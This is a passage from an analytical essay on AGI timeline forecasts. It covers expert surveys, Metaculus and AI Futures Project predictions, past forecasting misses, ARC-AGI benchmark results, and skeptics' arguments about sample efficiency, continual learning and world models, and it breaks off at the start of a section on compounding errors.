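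The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. It didn't directly ask when AGI would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement and, on the condition that it happened, the year 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with 2047 as the year. News reports tend to drop the condition. If the experts' chance of agreement by 2100 is 80%, and half of that falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. On the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. These overall figures are rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. The institute once presented an answer about panelists' opinions as an ordinary probability, and corrected its report after a critic objected.

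Forecasts on the website Metaculus are much earlier. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system that can pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. The system must also resolve ambiguous pronouns with 90% accuracy, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028. The stronger question requires a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, high scores on academic questions and programming problems, and the ability to assemble a complicated model car. Its median was October 2032. Most of these requirements are far below the level of a 90th-percentile professional in every office job, so the 2028 date is weak evidence of when AI could replace such people. That date also depends on whether anyone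 gives one system all four tests.

Other polls cover methods instead of dates. In early 2025 a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Skeptics often cite this figure, but the question did not define what counts as a current approach. Someone who thinks scaling won't be enough may also expect the missing ideas to arrive soon.

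The Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. But 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five, for a total of 66%. Because 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the sample must believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most five years away. A sample of 103 can't represent the field, but it shows that people can doubt scaling without expecting AGI to take a long time.

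For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the oldest survey here, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The overall median answer was 2040, and the group medians ranged from 2040 to 2050.

| Source | What has to happen | Who answered | When | Median |
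|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | Four groups of experts | 2012–13 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2,778 researchers in total, 1,714 on this question | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Sarma and colleagues, on the same survey | Full automation of labor: every occupation, better and more cheaply | Other respondents in that survey | October 2023 | 2116 |
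| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | HLMI | 1,580 researchers in total | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | Full automation of labor | Other respondents in that survey | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | AI experts; superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2050; 2047 (if before 2100) |
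| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Four tests of conversation, language, mathematics and a video game | About 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" | Harder tests, including assembling a model car | About 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Playtech, on Cybernews | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 103 researchers | October 2026 | Within three to five years |

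Stricter definitions don't reliably come with later dates in this table. The institute's experts gave a later year than the 2042 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for machines that can do *every* task, even though the institute's definition leaves out physical work and its panel answered 16 months later. Who answers and how they are asked can affect the date more than the definition does.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

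The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has published the most detailed short-term forecasts. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group later added a note explaining that 2027 had been its members' single most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

The group defines two of its milestones by what an AI company would choose. An Automated Coder exists when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. A third milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would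 let it automate all white-collar work. Only TED-AI resembles AGI, because a system that is poor at everything outside software and AI research could in principle meet the other two definitions. Those two also depend on a hypothetical choice, so outsiders might not be able to tell when a company had reached either one.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple method for dating the Automated Coder. They take the "uplift" from AI, meaning how many times faster it makes software engineers, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The wait is then

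months = d · log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which the milestone arrives, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. That requires log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028.

The inputs are uncertain. A controlled study by the AI evaluation group METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, estimated theirs at about 4. With the same U and d, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029 and an uplift of 4 moves it to autumn 2027. The date is not very sensitive to the starting uplift because each doubling takes so little time. A doubling time of ten months would double the wait, and the forecast would fail if the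 trend flattened.

The overall forecasts that month, which combined several methods, had very wide ranges. Eli Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. His median was January 2030, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Kokotajlo's was November 2027. All three medians had moved to earlier dates during the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

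On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect SAR in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They also call for such a slowdown, so if enough people take their warning seriously, SAR could fail to arrive in 2027 without proving the forecast wrong.

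The main reason for the change was a METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues take to imply that AI already speeds up that progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance in the most aggressive version of their model. They then tried several methods of forecasting the date. The earliest result, February 2027, came from keeping only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7 figure. The latest, mid-2028, came from extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

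The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on recent estimates of what AI is doing inside one company. If METR or Anthropic's employees have overestimated the speedup, most of the forecast dates would move later. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modeling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. The size of their revision shows that they take evidence seriously, but also that one report can change their forecasts a lot.

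Ege Erdil, the skeptic of short timelines introduced earlier, discussed the question with Kokotajlo that same month. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI) before 2029, and expected full automation around 2040. His date for full automation is well after the AI Futures Project's, but 58 years before that of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey. A 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years is also high for a skeptic. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years of progress would be compressed into two within the next few years, while superforecasters gave 8%.

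Shane Legg's forecast has hardly changed. In blog posts from about 2010, he predicted human-level AI around 2028, and in a 2023 interview he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028. At first, most of the field thought this wildly optimistic. His "minimal AGI" is a much lower standard than TED-AI.

### Where forecasters were too slow

None of these AGI dates has arrived yet, but the dates of many smaller forecasts have passed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of these smaller forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

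Todd's clearest case is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 he predicted that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the institute's panel. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Programming was similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026. According to Todd, the best score reached 53% before the end of 2025. If both figures refer to the same problems, AI passed the experts' forecast for 2026 before that year began.

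The panel's forecasts of time horizons (the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate) looked too low even sooner. In spring 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

The experts' longer forecast is hard to reconcile with their shorter one, in which the horizon grows from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, doubling every seven months. At that pace it would pass eight hours in the second half of 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The median answers to the two questions may have come from different experts, but it looks as though many panelists expected the recent trend to continue for a few months and then slow sharply. Todd thinks he made a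 similar mistake in early 2025. It was unclear then whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The largest miss is in mathematics. In the survey of December 2024, researchers' median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. VentureBeat reported a median of 27 years from the 2023 survey, or about 2050, so researchers had moved this milestone later while moving HLMI earlier. Forecasters who gave low odds often argued that such problems need new concepts, and that AI could only recombine known techniques. The Riemann Hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved about 28 years before the median date. Only a very strict judge would say the milestone is still unmet because Levent Alpöge steered the work and the AI didn't solve the problem unaided.

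Todd had given only a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. Forecasters often grade such estimates with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. If the Riemann proof counts as the event, Todd's forecast scores 0.86. Nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction, though one bad score doesn't make someone a bad forecaster, since 7% events sometimes happen.

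Some of the misses were about revenue, not test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd overestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the end of the year.

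He also agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and by his account it hasn't had one. The forecasters did underestimate how well AI would do on tests and how much customers would pay for it.

### Skeptics and executives

Gary Marcus makes many predictions, and those that have come due have had mixed results. For 2024 he expected no massive advance over GPT-4, no robust solution to hallucination (models making things up), and only modest lasting adoption by companies. For 2025 he expected no AGI, and agents that would be endlessly hyped but remain unreliable outside narrow uses. The hallucination prediction has held up very well, as testers still found high rates in GPT-6 Astra. The prediction about agents was half right, because the narrow use turned out to be large. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude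 Code, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release.

Marcus was badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of progress that followed, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus's better predictions were about how reliable AI systems would be. This one was about the hardest things they could do at their best, which a forecaster can badly misjudge even when he is right about reliability.

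Elon Musk has the weakest record of the three executives skeptics cite most. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it wouldn't. When the deadline passed, AI was still worse than almost all humans at some tasks, as even Todd, an optimist, has acknowledged. Marcus had the easier side, though, because a forecast that AGI won't arrive in a given year will be right every year until it does.

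In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that, as of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged. That was 20 months after the prediction, and the figure covers only one company, which makes its own AI and has a strong incentive to use it. Amodei's forecast was about a year too early for Anthropic and too early by an unknown amount for the industry as a whole. It was still closer than the view, held by many people in early 2025, that 90% was absurd on any schedule.

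Sam Altman hedged more, writing in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Agents did start doing paid work, mostly in software. But by Todd's figures, only 5.7% of work tasks were AI-assisted by the end of 2025, so output changed materially in a few kinds of company at most.

Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. This correction works tolerably for Amodei's claim about code, at least at Anthropic, but not for Musk's. It can't yet be tested on the AGI forecasts, because by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030.

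### Why better benchmark forecasts may not give better AGI dates

Forecasting errors on benchmarks don't justify correcting the AGI dates by the same proportion. Todd expected AI to take until 2030 to get close to a perfect score on FrontierMath, but it took about a year, roughly a fifth of the time. Cutting the institute's 24-year wait for AGI to a fifth would give 2031. But AGI forecasts involve reliability, cost and learning on the job, and a forecaster can misjudge the pace of mathematics without misjudging those.

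The misses are also less independent than they look, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's software tasks all test mathematics or programming, the work that suits reinforcement learning best. Forecasters who underestimated how well that training would work were bound to miss on all three, so the misses should count as closer to one failure than three. The misses are weak evidence about jobs in which good work is hard to recognize.

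Revenue is better evidence because customers can stop paying for a system that doesn't help them. But $100 billion a year is about a thousandth of the world economy, and AI could earn many times that while doing only a few kinds of work well.

A forecaster's record matters when the AGI date depends on what the forecaster got wrong. A panelist who gave 2050 partly because eight-hour tasks seemed four years away should now give an earlier year. A panelist who gave 2050 because they thought no model could retain the unwritten knowledge that offices are full of has much less reason to change. The published medians combine both kinds of panelist, so the medians alone don't show how far they should move.

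Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate against, and this applies to optimists as much as to skeptics. The first direct tests come at the end of 2027, when the AI Futures Project's date for SAR arrives and Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage ends.

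## The argument that models do not learn as people do

A forecaster can accept every benchmark result of 2026 and still expect AGI to take decades, on the grounds that the results show what models have learned but little about how they learn. People can pick up a skill with little practice, use it in unfamiliar surroundings, remember it next month, and guess how the physical world will respond to what they do. Skeptics argue that language models fall short in all four. They usually make these criticisms together, but each rests on separate evidence, and the past year's results have weakened some much more than others.

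### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Skeptics often illustrate it with AlphaStar, the system DeepMind built in 2019 to play StarCraft II, a fast strategy game. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. AlphaStar then practiced against versions of itself for what skeptics count as 60,000 years of game time and reached Grandmaster level, the rank of the top 200 players in each region.

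The usual comparison deliberately favors the machine by assuming that a person turns professional at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth. That is about 23 years of continuous play, compared with 60,000 years for the machine, so the person learned more than 2,500 times faster.

The division is right, but the inputs are debatable. A more realistic career of ten years at eight hours a day is only 3.3 years of continuous play, which raises the ratio to about 18,000. The machine's total also depends on which agents are counted, because DeepMind trained a league of them that practiced against one another. For an earlier version that beat two professionals, DeepMind reported up to 200 years of play per agent, only about nine times the imaginary person's 23 years. That figure understates the training involved, since each agent learned from opponents that had also trained for a long time.

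Some skeptics also claim that the imitation stage alone used a thousand to ten thousand times as much play as a person needs for the same skill. At ten minutes each, 971,000 games take about 162,000 hours, so the claim implies that a person needs only 16 to 162 hours. DeepMind rated the imitation-only agent above 84% of human players, and most people probably need several hundred hours to reach that level, so a ratio in the hundreds is more believable.

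Language models need even more data relative to people. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words. A child has heard or read something like 100 million words by age 13, about a hundred-thousandth as many.

The standard reply is that this comparison leaves out evolution. A newborn has a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts from random numbers. If pretraining does for the network what evolution did for the newborn, the fair comparison is between a person and an already pretrained model, each learning something new.

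This reply only partly succeeds. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each holding at most two bits, so its capacity is about 750 megabytes. At two bytes each, the parameters of a model the size of Qwen4-Max take up more than 6,000 times as much space. Evolution could have passed on a good way of learning and some basic expectations about objects and other people, but not encyclopedic knowledge. In childhood and at school, people learn much of what a model gets from pretraining, and they learn it from far less material.

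A better reply is that copies share what a model learns. Each person has to learn a skill from scratch, but a developer can train a model once and run as many copies as it has chips for. If a model needs 2,500 times as much practice as a person to learn a skill, it has still used less practice per worker once more than 2,500 copies are doing the job.

That works well for programming, which many employers need and which produces a lot of data. It works badly for psychotherapy, because therapists rarely record their sessions, for using a factory machine that appears in no videos, and for tasks that keep changing. Some strong StarCraft players suspect that AlphaStar's win rate leveled off because the few Grandmasters played it repeatedly and learned its habits. This conjecture is plausible, since a system that has stopped learning can't adapt as its opponents learn.

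AlphaStar also had no general pretraining, and it learned only by changing its parameters. A 2026 model can learn the rules of a new game while it plays, without changing its parameters, and the comparison with people is very different in that case.

### Generalization and the ARC puzzles

Generalization is the ability to handle situations unlike those in the training data. François Chollet, who views intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, designed the ARC puzzles to test this ability. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of small colored grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing old puzzles shouldn't help much.

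Language models did badly at this for years, and in 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5%. Chollet said on a podcast that year that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). In an August 2024 talk, summarized in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he attributed much of the models' apparent progress to superficial, brittle fixes. Developers were paying large workforces to write new training examples for the kinds of question that models got wrong.

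Four months later OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released harder grids in March 2025, and scores fell to the low single digits. By December the best scores had reached 40–50%.

Chollet was skeptical of this second rise. In remarks to *Fast Company* that funkervogt reposted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he said he believed OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" on computing to train for ARC-AGI-2, using the public puzzles to generate many more. He called this "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90% on both sets of grids by July 2026.

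ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and then plan a way to reach it. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports. The score for each level a model completes is

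(human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. Later levels count for more. Only moves count as actions, so the time a model spends thinking between them does not affect its score. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores 1%. To save money, the foundation planned to stop models at about five times the human number of attempts. With such a limit on actions, even the slowest successful run would score 4%.

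At the release, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. Under that limit, scores this low would mean that the models failed nearly every level rather than completing levels slowly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose sharply. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

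Astra also scored 99.9%, in a different harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards a model's reasoning after each move, except for the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that hidden reasoning and condenses older material when the conversation gets long, a process OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI had argued for these features in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a public game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level, while Sol solved all six levels with the features on.

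ARC Prize ran Astra at every level of reasoning effort in both harnesses, and recorded what each run cost:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
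| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also admits that its launch coverage, like many other reports, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's score in that harness was 62.7%. If the tripling that OpenAI found in July carried over to the games on the official test, Sol would have scored about 23% with its memory intact, so the harness can't account for all of Astra's lead.

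Live Science reports that researchers have warned that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimization. That criticism applies better to hand-built harnesses. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 used one to score 97.1% on a familiar game, but scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for any particular game. It lets the model retain its earlier reasoning, as human players do, so it is arguably fairer than the Standard harness for comparing models with people. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because the organization believes a future AGI should be able to win with only its own visible notes.

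The people who built the test had expected an AI to need much more exploration than a person, even when it solved a game. But Astra at maximum effort in the Adapter used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize now thinks frontier models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

The skeptics' own test may have gone against them. In April 2026 Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The first set of puzzles lasted about five years, the second a little over one, and the third less than six months.

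A skeptic can still suspect that practice on thousands of generated games accounts for some of Astra's efficiency. Chollet had expected developers to try such preemptive brute forcing again, at greater expense. But although he has the best reason to raise that objection, he changed his forecast instead. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported on September 5 that he considered progress twice as fast as he had predicted and now expected AGI sooner. An automated summary of one of his talks, on the site Summify, gives his prediction as 2030, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7, which would make him hardly a skeptic about dates, whatever he thinks of the methods.

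His doubts about methods may have held up better. Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The leap in ARC scores came with models that also use reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so he could be right about pretraining and still have underestimated the methods that followed. His own laboratory is working on program synthesis, in which a machine searches for a short program that explains the data it is given.

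After Astra, it is very hard to maintain the strong version of the generalization argument, that models like these can't work out unfamiliar rules. Another version, which some skeptics were still making in the autumn of 2025, was that trillions of words of model output hadn't included one correct new idea in any academic field. The Riemann proof refutes this, even allowing for Levent Alpöge's steering.

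The remaining doubt is how far the ability extends beyond closed games with fixed rules. A new employee, by contrast, may have to discover that two managers want different things, and may not learn for months whether a decision was good. ARC Prize warned at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

### Continual learning

Astra's two scores also show how much worse a model can do when it forgets its own reasoning. Within a game, a better harness fixes the problem. Over months of work the problem is more serious, because the model's weights don't change while people use it, so it can repeat a task a thousand times without getting better at it.

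Developers keep the weights fixed for several reasons. Millions of customers share the same model, so a change made for one would affect the rest. Separate weights for each customer would be expensive to store and run, and a customer who spent a year training a private copy might have to start again when the next model came out. Safety testing applies to a particular version, so a model that changed every day would need constant retesting.

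The deeper obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many facts and abilities, so adjusting them to store something new can damage what the network learned earlier. Developers avoid this in ordinary training by mixing all the material together, which they can't easily do with experience that arrives one day at a time.

Models rely on two substitutes for human-like learning. One is a long context, which Hendrycks and colleagues criticized as a workaround. It can work remarkably well, but its length is limited, it takes more computation to process as it grows, and models sometimes miss information in it. The other is notes that the model writes for a later session to read. Notes can hold facts and instructions, but skills are hard to write down.

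Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has featured many AI researchers, made the best-known case that this keeps AI out of real jobs. In a June 2025 essay, he asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends him away and writes instructions for the next one, but nobody learns to play, however good the instructions become. Patel had spent many hours trying to get models to help with his podcast, and found that they did some tasks reasonably well but didn't improve with feedback as a human editor would. He argued that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they go.

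Patel gave roughly even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected very fast change after that, because copies of such a system could work in every part of the economy at once and pool what they learned. In December 2025 he expected continual learning to improve gradually, and thought it might take another five to ten years to reach the human level.

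The saxophone is a good example because playing it is a physical skill that nobody can learn from a text alone. Much office work depends less on that kind of skill. A model that reads a company's style guide and the last 50 edited drafts may do better than a new employee in her first week. She will probably overtake it by her sixth month, when she knows which of the guide's rules the editor doesn't care about. How many jobs AI can take over therefore depends partly on how much of each job's knowledge someone could write down.

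Researchers have made some progress on changing the weights safely, mostly with small models. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write notes on a passage and then trained it on those notes, using reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers. Its accuracy on questions about passages no longer in its prompt rose from 33.5% to 47%. But when they trained it on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell.

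Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tried to reduce this forgetting that year. They gave a model many memory slots and, for each new fact, changed only the slots that the fact activated much more than ordinary text did. After the model had learned a set of new facts, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they adjusted all the weights. The method greatly reduced forgetting, but remembering facts is the easiest part of learning a job.

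Some skeptics think no such repair can be enough, because a model trained to imitate text has copied what people learned and not how they learn. To keep learning with fixed weights, it would have to carry out a whole learning process within its context, covering months of experience. This is a good argument against relying on context alone, but a weaker one against developers who keep changing the weights through reinforcement learning and release a new model every few months. Those developers already have a slow kind of continual learning, in which a new version can absorb what people learned from the last one. This can spread common skills, but it won't teach a model the habits of one particular office unless that office's data goes into the training.

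Continual learning, in which a model's weights change during use, would be useful in most workplaces only if the model's sample efficiency were also good. If the model needed 100 times as many examples as a person, a manager who shows a new employee a procedure five or ten times would have to show the model 500 or 1,000 times, and few managers would bother.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees that continual learning is a real problem but expects it to be solved soon. In April 2026 he listed it, along with memory and consistency, among the problems that researchers still had to solve before AGI. By October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, though in December 2025 he had still said five to ten years. He has inside knowledge but also a product to sell, so his new date is modest evidence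 at best. His position does show that someone can agree with Patel about what models lack without accepting Patel's dates.

### World models and other methods

Yann LeCun objects to what models learn from as well as how they learn. He often says that current systems lack even the intelligence of a cat. In the newsletter *AGI Forecasting*'s summary of his point, a cat can find its way around a room, remember where things are and plan a jump, whereas a language model has only read about such things. He wants machines to have an internal model, usually called a world model, that would predict what happens next and what would happen if the machine acted differently.

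Video looks like the natural material for this, but it is much harder to predict than text. A language model can assign a probability to each possible next token because the number of tokens is limited. There are far too many possible next frames to do the same for video, and most of the differences between them, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, don't matter.

LeCun's solution is to predict a summary of the next frame instead of its pixels. One network, the encoder E, turns a scene into a list of numbers. Another, the predictor P, takes the numbers for the current scene x and an action a, and tries to produce the numbers for the scene y that follows. Training reduces the error

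‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

which is the distance between the predicted summary and the real one. The encoder is free to leave out the leaves. Left to itself it would leave out everything, because an encoder that gives every scene the same numbers makes the error zero, so designers need additional techniques to prevent that. To plan, the machine tries out different actions in the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

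The design works on a small scale. In June 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which they trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. This undercuts the claim, which some skeptics still made that year, that AI can't learn usefully from video, though V-JEPA 2 is still far less capable than a cat. LeCun has since left Meta to pursue the approach at his own company.

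Language models have acquired world models of a sort without LeCun's design. When Astra played the ARC games, it invented a compact notation for the objects, the rules and the moves it planned. In a separate test that allowed it to write code, it wrote a pathfinding program for a maze game with guards, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. It is no longer plausible that a system built on a language model can't construct a model of its surroundings and plan with it, though LeCun can fairly object that a grid with exact rules is much easier to put into symbols than a kitchen.

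Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and another Turing Award winner, argued on Patel's podcast in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, the model has no goal in the world, so no outcome can show that it acted wrongly. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts throughout its life. Sutton thinks a general intelligence will have to learn the same way, from its own experience.

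The best result from his own research program comes from a 2024 paper in *Nature*, in which Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta gave standard networks thousands of small tasks in succession. The networks gradually lost the ability to learn anything new. On one series of image-recognition tasks, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model. Regularly resetting a few of the least-used units prevented the decline. The usual training method therefore fails at lifelong learning unless it is modified, but a fairly simple modification worked in these experiments. It is unclear whether it would work in a frontier model.

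Reinforcement learning already addresses part of Sutton's complaint. A model whose program fails its tests has a goal and learns from the consequences. But this learning happens in training, on tasks with a clear score, and stops when the developer releases the model. On this point, Sutton's objection is much the same as Patel's.

Even if LeCun or Sutton is right that AGI needs a new paradigm, the wait may not be long. In 2018 the first GPT model was an obscure research result, and seven years later its successors were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers with a promising new idea today would have better software and far more computing power and experienced colleagues than researchers had in 2018. AI companies have little reason to look hard for alternatives while the present methods keep improving. If those methods stalled, a lot of money and talent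 could quickly move into the search for new ones.

This reply is a strong objection to treating "it needs a breakthrough" as a synonym for "it is decades away", but a weaker reason to expect AGI soon. Much of today's hardware and software suits the networks that people train now and might be less useful for something very different. The 2018 comparison also counts from a time when the first GPT model already existed, whereas nobody knows when a new paradigm will be found. Seven years later, GPT models were still not AGI by most definitions, so a new paradigm that progressed at the same speed would need more than seven years from its first paper.

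## Mathematical arguments that language models have a ceiling

Some skeptics argue that AGI is mathematically out of reach, at least for systems that learn from data or write one token at a time. If they are right, no breakthrough would get such systems to AGI. Their derivations are mostly sound, so whether the conclusions apply to real systems depends on the premises.

### Compounding errors

The best-known argument comes from Yann LeCun, who wants to replace language models with systems that plan. A language model writes one token after another, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose the model makes a mistake at each step with probability e, and a single mistake spoils the result. The chance of getting n steps right is then

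(1 − e)^n

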